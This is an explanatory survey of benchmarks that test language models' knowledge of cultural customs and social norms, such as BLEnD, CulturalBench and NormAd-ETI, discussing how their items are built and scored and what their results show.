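# Benchmarks of cultural commonsense and social-norm knowledge in language models

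## What cultural commonsense is and how a benchmark tests it

Benchmarks of cultural commonsense are sets of questions that test whether a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue or answer other text) knows how people in different societies ordinarily behave and what they expect of one another. Most of the questions are about small matters, such as whether a host in Indonesia opens a wrapped present as soon as a guest hands it over. According to Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture*, a page of an Australian reference work on customs around the world, the host does not.

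A model needs very little logic or vocabulary to answer this correctly, but it must know that people have customs about when to open a gift. The Indonesian custom is to wait, so the practice at English-language birthday parties, where everyone watches the gifts being unwrapped, doesn't apply. Cultural Atlas' *Malaysian Culture* gives the same rule for Malaysia.

Commonsense is what nearly everyone knows without having looked it up. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples that lemons are sour and that a biological mother is older than her child. Cultural commonsense is everyday knowledge that nearly everyone in one community takes for granted and that differs between communities. The paper's examples are the red wedding dress, usual in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy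 or France, and the belief that a visitor brings a gift, which it ascribes to Romania, Japan and Russia but not to the United States or Finland. Statements about what people in a country do always oversimplify a little (some Americans bring wine to dinner, for example), but the whole field uses them. Few people write such knowledge down, because everyone in their community already has it, and this makes it hard for a program to learn from text. Those who do write it down are often writing for foreigners, as the editors of Cultural Atlas are.

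Shen and colleagues define cultural commonsense to include values, beliefs, norms and behaviours, and the example of the present shows why it helps to distinguish them. Leaving the present wrapped is a practice among hosts in Indonesia. It would also be a social norm if people thought a host *ought* to leave it wrapped, and guests would think a little less of one who tore it open. A social norm is an unwritten rule about behaviour that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Etiquette is the part of these rules that concerns polite conduct on occasions such as meals, visits and presents. A value is more abstract, a general good that a rule may serve, such as modesty. The Indonesian page gives no reason for waiting, but the Malaysian page explains a related custom: people refuse a gift before accepting it to show that they are not greedy. A model couldn't work out the rule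 about wrapping just from the fact that a society prizes modesty, because a host who dislikes looking greedy might just as well open the present straight away and praise what is inside.

### What people do and what they approve of

A standard philosophical account of norms comes from Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*. She defines a social norm by the beliefs and preferences of the people who live with it. Take a rule R, a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict, and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

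- They know that R exists and applies to S.
- They prefer to follow R in S, provided that (a) they believe enough of P follows it, and (b) they believe enough of P expects them to follow it. For some people (b) has force only if the others might also punish or reward them.

Bicchieri calls (a) an empirical expectation and (b) a normative expectation. The "provided that" condition separates social norms from other shared behaviour. Suppose three hosts all leave their presents wrapped. The first likes to open things alone and would carry on whatever the neighbours did, so hers is a habit, like Bicchieri's example of brushing one's teeth. The second does it because everybody does, would switch if they switched, and does not think anyone would mind either way. Bicchieri calls this a descriptive norm, and fashions are the usual example. The third is the only one following a social norm. She waits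 because others wait and because she believes they think she should, and she would stop if she lost either belief.

An observer who only counted unopened gifts could not tell the three kinds of host apart. Prohibitions make this harder, because when a prohibition works, nobody sees the forbidden act. So "do hosts in Indonesia open gifts at once?" and "is it rude for a host in Indonesia to open a gift at once?" are different questions that need different evidence, even if a dataset groups them under one label.

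Etiquette is hard to place in this scheme. Bicchieri first groups its rules with traffic rules as conventions, which each person benefits from following as long as others do. Later in the same chapter, she observes that manners can come to signal respect, that people then resent a breach (such as an acquaintance failing to greet them in the street), and that such manners are social norms. Whether the Indonesian gift rule is a convention or a social norm depends on how a guest would feel on seeing it broken, which a list of customs does not show.

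The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief, which is a person's own view of what people ought to do, from a normative expectation, which is a view about what *others* think people ought to do. The two can differ. In one American survey from the early 1970s, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. Asking them "do you mind?" would have recorded no norm, while asking "do people here mind?" would have recorded a fairly strong one. Neither wording is wrong, but the difference matters when collecting correct answers for a benchmark, because a question about what is "acceptable" in a country doesn't specify which kind of view the respondent should give.

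### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In cultural benchmarks, the task is usually to answer questions about customs, the metric is usually the percentage of correct answers, and the phenomenon is whatever "cultural" refers to in the benchmark's title.

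*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) is a small benchmark of questions about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. Annotators, the people who write or label the data, came from all five countries. They listed things that exist everywhere but take different forms, such as the colour of a wedding dress. They avoided the names of festivals and presidents, because such rare words are hard for a model in some languages for reasons unrelated to custom. They then wrote sentences with a gap for the answer and a slot for the country. Translating these into Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, and paraphrasing each sentence several ways, produced 3,125 prompts from 16 concepts.

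Other teams take their items from web pages, reference works or a language model, and the choice of source affects whose account of a custom the benchmark includes. NormAd-ETI, a later set, takes its norms from Cultural Atlas itself. Bean and colleagues found new hand-written items in 43.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed and items written by a language model in 31.2%; some benchmarks had both.

The gold answer is the answer a benchmark counts as correct. For GeoMLAMA, annotators familiar with each country supplied the answers. Yin and colleagues then surveyed people about their own countries and kept the answers that a majority supported. The survey drew 33 responses, or between six and seven per country. That may well be enough to establish the colour of a wedding dress, but it is weak evidence for what "Indians" eat or how they behave.

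In GeoMLAMA, a model chooses from a list that contains the right answers for all five countries and some decoys of the same kind. For the wedding dress question, the list includes red, white, yellow, black and blue. This is a good design because the American answer is always an option when the question is about China, and a model that picks it has made an informative mistake.

Scoring takes more care than one might expect. The models that Yin and colleagues tested assign a probability to each candidate, and a raw probability favours words that are common in the training text. A model might prefer "knives" to "chopsticks" for China merely because "knives" turns up more often. They therefore ran every prompt twice, with the country and without it, and subtracted:

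$$s_e = l_e - l'_e$$

Here $l_e$ is the average log-probability of the tokens of candidate $e$ when the prompt names the country, and $l'_e$ is the same average when it does not. The value $s_e$ measures how far naming the country moves the model towards $e$. If question $i$ has $g_i$ gold answers, $c_i$ is the number of gold answers among the $g_i$ candidates with the highest $s_e$. The score for the whole set is $\sum c_i / \sum g_i$.

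Their example is the staple food of Iran, for which the gold answers are rice and bread. A model whose top two candidates are noodles and rice scores one out of two. Shen and colleagues later put the GeoMLAMA questions to models that reply in free text, and counted a reply as correct if it contained any one of the gold answers. "Noodles and rice" would then get full marks, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

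Every score also has a chance level, which is what blind guessing would earn. Shen and colleagues put it at about 25% for their questions, which have four candidates on average. For yes-or-no questions it is 50%. A model that scores 60% on both kinds has covered a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the yes-or-no questions, and nearly half on the four-way questions. The chance level can also differ between countries on the same question. If a question lists eight foods and asks for a staple, a single guess is right 25% of the time for Iran, which has two staples on the list, but 12.5% of the time for a country with only one. This matters because researchers in this field mostly care about the performance gap, the difference between a model's scores for two cultures, countries or languages on the same kind of question. A gap of a few points may be real, or it may come from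 different chance levels or from luck. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Four abilities and one worry

Researchers have used this machinery to test four rather different abilities. The wrapped present can serve for all of them.

- Recalling a practice: the model says what hosts in Indonesia usually do with a present. The gold answer is a report of behaviour.
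- Judging acceptability: the model reads a short story in which the host rips the paper off at the door, and says whether that was all right. Now the gold answer is a verdict, and it rests on normative expectations.
- Estimating differences between societies: the model puts a number on how many people in Indonesia, and how many in Canada, would find the ripping rude, and the researcher compares the numbers with a survey. A model can be right about which country minds more and badly wrong about how much more.
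- Acting on a norm: nobody mentions norms at all. A user in Jakarta wants a running order for a housewarming party, and the model either schedules the unwrapping for the moment the guests arrive or does not.

In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) argue for testing recall and judgement separately. They note that earlier work mostly asked models direct questions, such as whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India. They instead give the model a story about someone eating with the left hand and vary the information that accompanies it. If the story comes with the rule, the model only has to apply it. If it comes with the name of the country and a broad value such as "hygiene in dining", the model has to supply the rule itself, and with the country alone it has even less to go on. A wrong verdict in this last case could mean that the model lacks knowledge of the rule or that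 it has the knowledge but fails to use it. The version that includes the rule helps distinguish between these explanations. People can also know a rule without following it, as when someone who has read etiquette guides still tears the paper off a gift on receiving it, while a visitor who has only just learned the rule can judge the story correctly.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and it determines whether a score on any of these tasks can be called "cultural competence". The concept comes from psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave it its classic treatment in the 1950s, and is used for traits such as personality that can't be observed directly. Two forms of it matter for cultural benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. For example, models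 that do well on one team's questions about Indonesian visits should also do well on another team's. A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not simply follow those of tests of something else. If Swahili questions about Kenyan customs rank models in exactly the same order as a Swahili grammar test, the questions may be measuring Swahili ability. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity.

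### From English-only sets to many countries

The best-known early commonsense benchmarks were in English and did not distinguish between countries. PIQA covers physical commonsense, meaning how everyday objects behave and what people can do with them. Social IQa covers people's feelings and intentions in ordinary situations. Social Chemistry 101 is a large collection of rules of thumb about acceptable conduct, but it does not label whose rules they are. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, describe early evaluations in general as taking a universal or Western-centred view.

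As early as 2006, a study mentioned by Shen and colleagues compared commonsense statements from volunteers in Brazil, Mexico and the United States and found differences in eating habits, among other things. In 2020 another group used questionnaires to compare weddings and funerals in the United States and India. Multilingual benchmarks such as XCOPA and X-CSR also existed, but their makers had translated the questions from English. A question about birthday presents at an American party, for example, would still be about American customs after translation into Hindi. Yin and colleagues object that this approach leaves no room for knowledge specific to a region.

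GeoMLAMA, in 2022, added to earlier work on the subject by asking the same question with a different gold answer for each country, in five languages and in a form that other researchers could rerun. From 2024, benchmarks such as NormAd-ETI, BLEnD and CulturalBench were much broader. NormAd-ETI has 2,633 stories from 75 countries, and BLEnD spans 16 countries and 13 languages. Binegde and Zhang (2026) tested 15 models on BLEnD in *Exploring cultural commonsense in multilingual large language models*. IndoCulture, also from 2024, instead divides a single country into eleven provinces. This is useful because norms can vary within a country, as the Cultural Atlas page that supplied the gift question shows. Below the rule about not opening presents at once, its editors add that Chinese Indonesians may decline a gift two or three times before taking it, that Muslim Indonesians should not receive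 anything with pork or alcohol in it, and that Hindu Indonesians should not receive leather.

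## Questions about everyday practice in different countries

Recall is the simplest of the four abilities to test, but it still takes a lot of work. BLEnD, for example, put the same 500 questions to residents of sixteen places.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday knowledge too mundane for Wikipedia, such as what people keep in the backyard or which musical instruments young people play. It spans sixteen places and thirteen languages, including low-resource ones such as Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. Thirteen of the places are countries, from the United States and China to Ethiopia and North Korea, and the other three are the regions of West Java in Indonesia, Assam in India, and northern Nigeria.

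At least two natives of each place wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. The team told them to avoid yes-or-no questions and stereotyped topics, such as who looks after the children at home. It then removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one place, leaving 500 templates like "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The team replaced "your country" with each place's name, and native speakers translated the questions. Every place has its questions in both English and a local language, except the United States and the United Kingdom, which have them only in English. The full set has 15,000 questions.

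Five people from each place then answered each question in their own language, giving up to three short answers. Anyone who did not know could say so, and the team looked for a replacement. One or two annotators per place merged answers that meant the same thing (such as "go to bed" and "sleep"), translated everything into English and counted how many of the five had given each answer.

For eight of the countries, the team recruited between 40 and 119 annotators each on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The other eight places had no such pool, so in each one the same five people answered every question. The five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and four had a master's degree, so a score for "Ethiopia" measures agreement with that narrow group. All five annotators from Assam were women. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North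 Korea.

### Scoring one question

One question was about street food. Four of the five Americans said hot dogs, one said hamburgers and one said tacos. All five Mexicans said tacos, and some also said quesadillas or tamales. Everyone in Azerbaijan said only doner kebab. In Ethiopia, four people said chips and two said qollo, a snack of roasted grain.

A model's reply earns a point if it contains any answer on the list for that place, however few people gave it. "Hot dogs" is right for the United States, and so is "tacos", on the strength of one vote. "Pizza" is wrong, because nobody happened to mention it. For Ethiopia "chips" is right and "injera", the flatbread that every guidebook describes, is wrong. Software first reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "hot dog" matches "hot dogs". If $s_{q,c}$ is the point (1 or 0) for question $q$ about place $c$, and $Q$ is the set of questions,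 the score is a plain percentage:

$$S(c) = \frac{100}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s_{q,c}$$

Myung and colleagues put each question to the model with two prompts, one plain and one with an instruction to answer as a person from the place in question, and averaged the results. They left out questions that three or more annotators could not answer.

Accepting answers that only one resident gave is better than accepting only the most popular answer, which would have marked many residents wrong about their own country. The most popular answer drew an average of 3.16 of the five votes, so on a typical question nearly two in five residents did not give it. Even under the lenient rule, a sixth resident would not score 100%, and would probably do worse in northern Nigeria, where the most popular answer drew 2.78 votes on average, than in South Korea, where it drew 3.50.

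As a side effect, the rule makes a long list of accepted answers easier to match than a short one. The American lists average 4.38 answers and the Ethiopian lists 2.55. This is the problem of unequal chance levels again, in a format where one would not expect it. List length can't be the main reason for the low Ethiopian scores, though, because models do badly on Assam, which has the longest lists (4.65 answers), while GPT-4 reached 81% on South Korea, which has short ones (2.83).

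### The 79 and the 12

The original study tested models from 2023 and 2024, the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Sixteen of them averaged 79.22% for the United States, 69.08% for Spain, 50.78% for Iran, 41.92% for North Korea, 21.18% for northern Nigeria and 12.18% for Ethiopia. Models did worse on food and holidays than on education and working life.

The first and last of these averages are the most widely repeated. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed survey of research on AI risks, presents them as a contrast between 79% and 12%. The 79% is for questions in English about the United States, and the 12% is for questions in Amharic about Ethiopia. Because the language differs as well as the country, the gap is not a reliable measure of how much more models know about one country than the other.

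BLEnD also has the Ethiopian questions in English, so the two countries can be compared in the same language. GPT-4 scored 83.2% on the United States, 25.9% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 46.0% on Ethiopia in English. Using English for both countries narrows its gap from 57 points to 37, about 65% of the original size. The averages for twelve of the stronger models are 82%, 15% and 42% respectively, so about 60% of their gap remains. The most extreme case is HyperCLOVA X, a model from the South Korean company Naver, which scored 1.5% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 45.3% in English. Its English score is within a point of GPT-4's, so its low Amharic score was mostly not due to a lack of information about Ethiopia.

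So the performance gap between the two countries is large in English too, but the familiar figures overstate it by more than half. The remaining 37 points also need careful interpretation, because the American answers were originally in English, whereas every Ethiopian answer in the English test is a translation, and food names can be translated in many ways. For example, the top answer on the South Korean list for street food is *tteokbokki*, which the annotators translated as "stir-fried rice cakes". A model that answers "tteokbokki" in English has named the right dish, but it gets the point only if the list includes that spelling.

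This may partly explain why models often did better in a local language than in English. GPT-4 scored 79.0% on Spain in Spanish and 67.9% in English, and it scored 81.0% on South Korea in Korean and 69.7% in English. Myung and colleagues found this advantage for well-resourced languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but the reverse for Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic. They concluded that a local language helps once a model is good enough at it.

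The individual scores suggest that the point at which a model is good enough to do better in the local language differs from model to model. Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language than in English for West Java, Assam, Azerbaijan and every other place except Ethiopia. On northern Nigeria, GPT-4 did better in Hausa (45.9%) than in English (37.7%), although Hausa is a low-resource language and the sixteen models together scored only 21% in it. A developer choosing a language for questions about Nigeria would have to test the particular model.

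### Two Koreas and one language

North and South Korea speak nearly the same language, but GPT-4's scores for the two countries were far apart. In Korean, it scored 80.95% on questions about the South and 49.32% on questions about the North, a gap of 31.63 points. In English the gap was 23 points. Scores for Spain and Mexico, which also share a language, differed by only a few points. The obvious explanation is the scarcity of text from and about daily life in North Korea.

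Other factors probably also contributed to GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea. Korean differs somewhat between the two states, and reviewers found that 18% of a sample of these answers used words that only South Koreans use. Some of these may have been the right thing under the wrong name. Most of the annotators had also spent more of their lives outside North Korea than in it. But many of the errors were plainly about content, with GPT-4 describing South Korean life when asked about the North.

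The same review gives some idea of what models do when they lack everyday knowledge. Of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia, 48% were stereotypes, mostly about food and festivals. Asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 kept answering "seblak", a famous dish from the region, regardless of the question. Asked for the best-known basketball player in Azerbaijan, it made one up. Naming a famous dish particularly lowers scores on BLEnD, where residents asked about street food in Ethiopia said "chips".

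### Wrong answers from other countries

Free-text replies are awkward to grade, so Myung and colleagues also built 37,557 multiple-choice items, all in English. The correct option is the answer that residents of the target place gave most often. The three wrong options each come from a different place, where at least two residents gave that answer. GPT-4 removed any candidate that meant the same as one of the target place's own answers, or was a broader or narrower term for one, and made up filler options when too few candidates remained. An item about street food in Ethiopia might offer chips, tacos, hot dogs and doner kebab.

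A wrong choice is then informative, as in GeoMLAMA. But a model can also find the right answer by elimination. If it associates tacos with Mexico, hot dogs with the United States and doner kebab with somewhere nearer Turkey, it can choose chips without any knowledge of Ethiopia.

The multiple-choice items also weight topics unevenly, because one question can produce many items, one for each combination of three wrong options. Holidays and leisure account for 92 of the 500 templates but 2,135 of the 3,699 items about Iran, so Iran's multiple-choice score largely reflects performance on that topic.

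Models did better in the multiple-choice format, partly because the team had dropped questions on which the annotators all disagreed. The places ranked in nearly the same order, and their average multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.98 with their average short-answer scores in English and at 0.93 with those in local languages. The format affects how low Ethiopia's scores are much more than it affects Ethiopia's rank, which is near the bottom either way.

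### CulturalBench and the price of a strict format

In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) criticize *BLEnD* because its annotators supplied answers but nobody checked the finished multiple-choice items. They set out to build a harder test in which residents vet every question. They collected the questions by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

Each participant started with a custom they knew first-hand, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned the custom into a question with four options, which the participant corrected. A second AI system then tried to answer it. If the system answered correctly, the participant revised the question until the system got it wrong, with suggestions from the platform such as rephrasing the question in the negative. This produced 2,486 questions. Five people from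 each region, all nationals who had grown up there, then marked every option they thought was correct. Chiu and colleagues kept only the questions where at least four of them agreed on an answer, which left 1,227 questions covering 45 countries and regions.

In CulturalBench, more than half of the beliefs that participants wrote down about their own cultures received, as worded, fewer than four out of five votes and were removed. BLEnD keeps such disagreement in its answer lists.

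The questions come in two formats. CulturalBench-Easy is ordinary multiple choice. One item asks what people in Nepal should avoid doing with their feet, and the model has to pick the right combination from four statements. The correct answer is pointing the soles at others and wearing shoes inside someone's home. CulturalBench-Hard has the model judge each of the four statements separately as true or false, which turns 1,227 questions into 4,908 judgements. A question counts as correct only if all four judgements are correct. CulturalBench mixes questions about norms, such as the one about feet, with questions about practices, such as the one about tissues.

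In October 2024 the best of 30 models, GPT-4o, scored about 88% on Easy and 61.5% on Hard. The weakest, the small model Llama 3 8B, scored 21.4% on Hard. People scored 92.4% on Easy and 92.6% on Hard. Chiu and colleagues interpret the models' lower scores on Hard as a sign that multiple choice lets models use shortcuts. This has some support, since a program that was not given the question, and picked the option whose numerical representation was closest to that of the culture's name, scored 40% on Easy, well above chance.

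But a good part of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and suppose its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all four right is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

so a model that is right nine times out of ten scores 66%. Blind guessing falls from 25% to about 6%. Working backwards from GPT-4o's 61.5% gives an accuracy of 88.6% per judgement, practically the same as its score on Easy. One could hardly tell from the two headline numbers that anything had changed except the way of counting.

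The 88.6% estimate treats the judgements as independent, which is only approximately true. A model that accepts the wrong word for Singaporean exasperation will often reject the right one too, making two errors but failing only one question. GPT-4o's real accuracy per judgement is therefore probably somewhat below 88.6%. The strict rule is still useful because it prevents a model from earning credit by answering "false" to everything. On a question with one right answer, such a model would get three of the four judgements right, but the rule gives it zero.

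The difference between people and models is still serious. By the same arithmetic, 92.6% for people means about 98% per judgement, so people would be wrong about 2 times in 100 and GPT-4o about 11 times. These error rates give a better idea of the difference than the scores of 92.6% and 61.5% do.

Some of the gap between residents and models also comes from how the questions were chosen. The set kept questions that an AI system had failed and on which four out of five residents agreed. Residents were therefore bound to score well, and models to score lower than they would on an ordinary sample of customs. This selection suits a benchmark meant to leave models room to improve, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how much of a culture a model knows.

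Comparisons within CulturalBench are less affected by these problems. GPT-4o and the other leading models scored nearly 20 points lower on questions with several right answers. For example, when asked which utensils people in China use, they tended to choose chopsticks and leave out the spoon. All the models did poorly on questions about South America and the Middle East and well on those about North America and South Asia. Chiu and colleagues attribute the stronger results to the amount of American text on the web and the number of Indians who work as annotators.

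### Which gaps had narrowed by 2026

In 2026 BLEnD became a shared task, a public contest in which many teams run their systems on the same test. For *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) added 17 pairs of a language and a place, including Irish in Ireland and Tamil in Sri Lanka, and asked native speakers to check the multiple-choice items. Sixty-two teams entered, and the rules forbade training on the questions.

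On the original questions, one team, king001, scored 97.8% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 100% on China in Chinese with a system that combined GPT-5.2 with a search through a knowledge base. Residents of China gave the same answers as each other only some of the time, so a perfect score probably means that the system had seen the lists of answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that the makers of recent models had trained on the answers, which had been public since 2024. On the new questions, the same system averaged 59.5%, the same score as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no search.

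GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran for comparison, is the more useful guide, although it dates from April 2025 and is now several generations old. Its scores on the original places look normal and can be compared with those of GPT-4 from two years earlier. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model scored for a place than for the United States (83.2% for GPT-4 and 80.2% for GPT-4.1).

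| Place | Local language, GPT-4 | Local language, GPT-4.1 | English, GPT-4 | English, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 57.3 | 44.8 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| Assam | 34.1 | 32.6 | 29.1 | 26.0 |
| Azerbaijan | 21.1 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Algeria | 15.6 | 21.6 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| Greece | 12.8 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| China | 5.9 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 |

None of the six gaps in English changed by much more than three points. The clear improvements are in Amharic and Azerbaijani. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 handles those two languages better than GPT-4 did, but its knowledge of daily life where they are spoken has barely improved. For Ethiopia, this means that nearly all of the remaining gap also appears when the questions are in English.

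The comparison is rough because the 2026 scores come from a single prompt and a stricter matching rule. They also seem to include the questions that most annotators could not answer, which Myung and colleagues had left out. Northern Nigeria had the most of these questions, and its score in Hausa fell from 45.9% to 32.4%. This drop is therefore weak evidence that the newer model knows less Hausa. The change in scoring could also account for the wider gap in Arabic.

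The gap between scores on South Korea and North Korea shows little sign of closing. Among teams whose scores look uncontaminated, K-NLPers scored 78.0% on South Korea and 49.2% on North Korea in Korean, and GUIR scored 76.4% and 46.6%. Both gaps are close to 30 points, compared with 31.63 for GPT-4. GPT-4.1 has a similar gap between two of the new places, scoring 65.2% on Singapore and 38.6% on Sri Lanka, both in Tamil.

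Results for the new places also complicate the idea that models do well on Western countries and poorly on others. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% for Ireland in English but 41.0% in Irish, below its English score for Ethiopia. The corresponding figures for the Basque Country were 53.6% and 46.0%. Among the Arabic-speaking countries, it scored 64.6% for Egypt and 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic, while the gap in English was 15 points. Scores in French and Japanese were 11 or 12 points higher than those in English, as the 2024 study would predict, but for Ecuador GPT-4.1 did worse in Spanish than in English, even though Spanish is a very well-resourced language.

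Multiple-choice questions no longer separate the systems much. On the new questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% in that format and the winning team averaged 94.8%. The gap between formats is most striking for Bulgaria, where GPT-4.1 picked the right option 99% of the time but produced an acceptable answer in English only 57% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the multiple-choice questions are the ones with clearer answers. Still, 57% is the more relevant figure for a user in Sofia who asks for advice, because the system will have to produce the answer itself.

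An automatic score may also be too low. The GUIR team had people regrade its system's short answers about Iran in Persian, a language in which one word can take many forms, and they scored the answers 18 points higher than the automatic scorer had. By the automatic scores, the system did 12 points worse on Iran in Persian (64.0%) than on the United States (75.8%), so the scorer's error on the Persian answers is larger than this gap. English answers presumably lose fewer points this way, but without the same check on them, it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

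## Judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country

A model may know that hosts in Indonesia leave a present wrapped and still misjudge a story in which a host opens one. NormAd-ETI tests this second ability, using very short stories about manners. For each story, the model has to say whether what a character did was acceptable. A corrected release of the set has 2,615 stories, of which 943 carry the label Yes (acceptable), 875 No and 797 Neutral. Three of the examples that Rao and colleagues give show what the labels mean:

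- India, Yes. Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand. The rule is to pass things with the right hand or with both.
- Egypt, No. Michael empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The rule is to leave a little food, as a sign of abundance and appreciation.
- Mexico, Neutral. Alex is having lunch at a friend's house, and when another friend turns up he offers her some of his meal. The rule is that it is okay to compliment the food whether or not one likes it, which has nothing to do with the story.

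The stories don't name a country. A separate line in the prompt gives the rule, the country with an abstract value, or the country alone. For Michael's story, the country is Egypt and the value is respect for the host's effort in preparing the meal. The possible answers are Yes, No and Neither.

### From a list of customs to a verdict

The customs come from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas. CultureLens, a later test of whether models follow norms in conversation, uses the same source. For each country and type of occasion, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write nine stories, three for each label (Yes, No and Neutral), each with a rule and a value. The model based the Yes and No stories on that country's customs and the Neutral stories on those of a country in a different part of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into eight clusters by history and World Values Survey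 responses. GPT-4 then checked the stories in three rounds, and the team removed 93 that failed further checks.

The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo required every rule to prescribe something, with openings such as "One must..." or "It is okay to...", but the Cultural Atlas often just describes what people do. If an entry reports that Indonesians do not open gifts at once, the rule becomes that one should wait, and a story about a host who doesn't wait is labelled No. This treats the custom as a social norm, although nobody asked Indonesian guests whether they mind. Rules that begin with "It is okay to..." are even odder, because they give permission, and someone who doesn't use a permission hasn't broken a rule. The labels also don't show how serious a violation is, so a small lapse and a serious insult both count as No, whereas graded survey ratings would distinguish them.

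Rao and colleagues had crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India check a sample of 300 stories. Given the story and the rule, the workers confirmed the label by majority vote 87% of the time. They compared the rules with the Cultural Atlas text, so their votes show whether the stories were faithful to that source, not whether people in the 75 countries agree with it.

### People and models in the original study

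People did well on the stories. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 of them with the rule shown and matched the labels 95.6% of the time. For the version that gives a country and a value, Rao and colleagues recruited three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea, who judged 12 stories about their own country and scored 91.6%. They judged only 36 stories in total, so they got about three wrong. No one was tested on the version that gives only the country.

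The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. When given the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6% and the small open model Mistral 7B scored 81.8%. The best models scored between 59% and 63% when given a country and a value, and between 51% and 56% when given only the country. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because a model from the same family wrote the stories.

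Rao and colleagues also tested the models on the stories with no context line. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4 got 44% right with no context and 49% with the country, and Mistral 7B went from 48% to 54%. So these models could have got most of their country-only score without knowing where the story took place. This isn't surprising, because many of the stories that follow a rule would be fine anywhere, such as one where Alice passes a plate with her right hand.

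The best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on stories from the map's African-Islamic cluster, which includes Saudi Arabia. Larger models and better training methods raised scores overall, but more so for the English-speaking countries. Rao and colleagues suggest that such models are better at exploiting Western cultural cues. The difference also appeared when the prompt contained the rule, such as the Egyptian one about leaving food, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

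When given the rule, the five strongest models averaged 94% on Yes stories, 85% on No and 42% on Neutral. The students scored 98% on Neutral stories. Rao and colleagues attribute the models' low Neutral scores to possible overconfidence, and their higher Yes scores to a tendency to agree.

### What the Neutral label means

Alex's story suggests a different explanation. If a model is given only the word "Mexico" and the story of Alex sharing his lunch, the natural answer is Yes, since it is hard to think of anywhere that people would object. The gold answer is Neutral because GPT-4 Turbo paired the story with a rule about compliments. But the rule is not in the prompt, so the model cannot determine that it is irrelevant to the story.

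Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) focus on this problem in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, an audit of NormAd-ETI. Their study is a recent preprint that tests seven models on only this benchmark, and they did not have people relabel the stories. Their central objection doesn't depend on the experiments, though, because it follows from how Rao and colleagues built the benchmark.

Under the writing instructions, a Neutral story had a character who disregards "a completely different" rule, and the right answer to its question was "Irrelevant". The tested models received the option "Neither" instead, without a definition. "Neither" could mean that the rule does not apply, or that the act is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, and a sensible reader might well choose the second meaning.

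The corrected release replaced 219 of the Neutral stories and changed the country attached to all 797. In the first release, this was the country for which GPT-4 Turbo had written the story. In the corrected release, it is an incidental country used in constructing the Neutral version. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule is to dress neatly and avoid old clothes. The story originally belonged to Austria, but the country-only prompt gives Peru. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, answered Neither when it saw the rule about clothes, and No when it saw only "Peru". No would be a good answer if Peruvian hosts dislike early guests, but it counts as an error because the expected answer is still Neither.

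Most of the stories are about things like greeting a host or sharing food, and it is hard to believe that any country has no customs about these. A model with perfect knowledge of Peru could in principle answer Neither because no Peruvian custom covered the act, but probably few stories would justify the answer on that ground. The automatic checks on Neutral stories tested whether the paired rule was relevant, but did not establish that the country had no other custom covering the act.

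### Two decisions in one answer

Singh and colleagues separate two decisions that the benchmark combines. Applicability is whether a norm is relevant to the behaviour, and conformity is whether the behaviour follows a norm that applies. The rule about leaving food applies to Michael's story, and Michael breaks it. The rule about compliments does not apply to Alex's story, so he neither follows nor breaks it.

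To measure applicability and conformity separately, they wrote two new prompts. For the applicability test, they removed the question about acceptability from the end of the story and asked the model only whether the rule (or the country's norms) was relevant to what the character did. For the conformity test, they used only the 1,818 stories labelled Yes or No, and the model had to choose between those two answers.

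Plain accuracy is a poor measure of applicability, because the rule applies in 69.5% of the stories, and a model that always said so would score 69.5%. Singh and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

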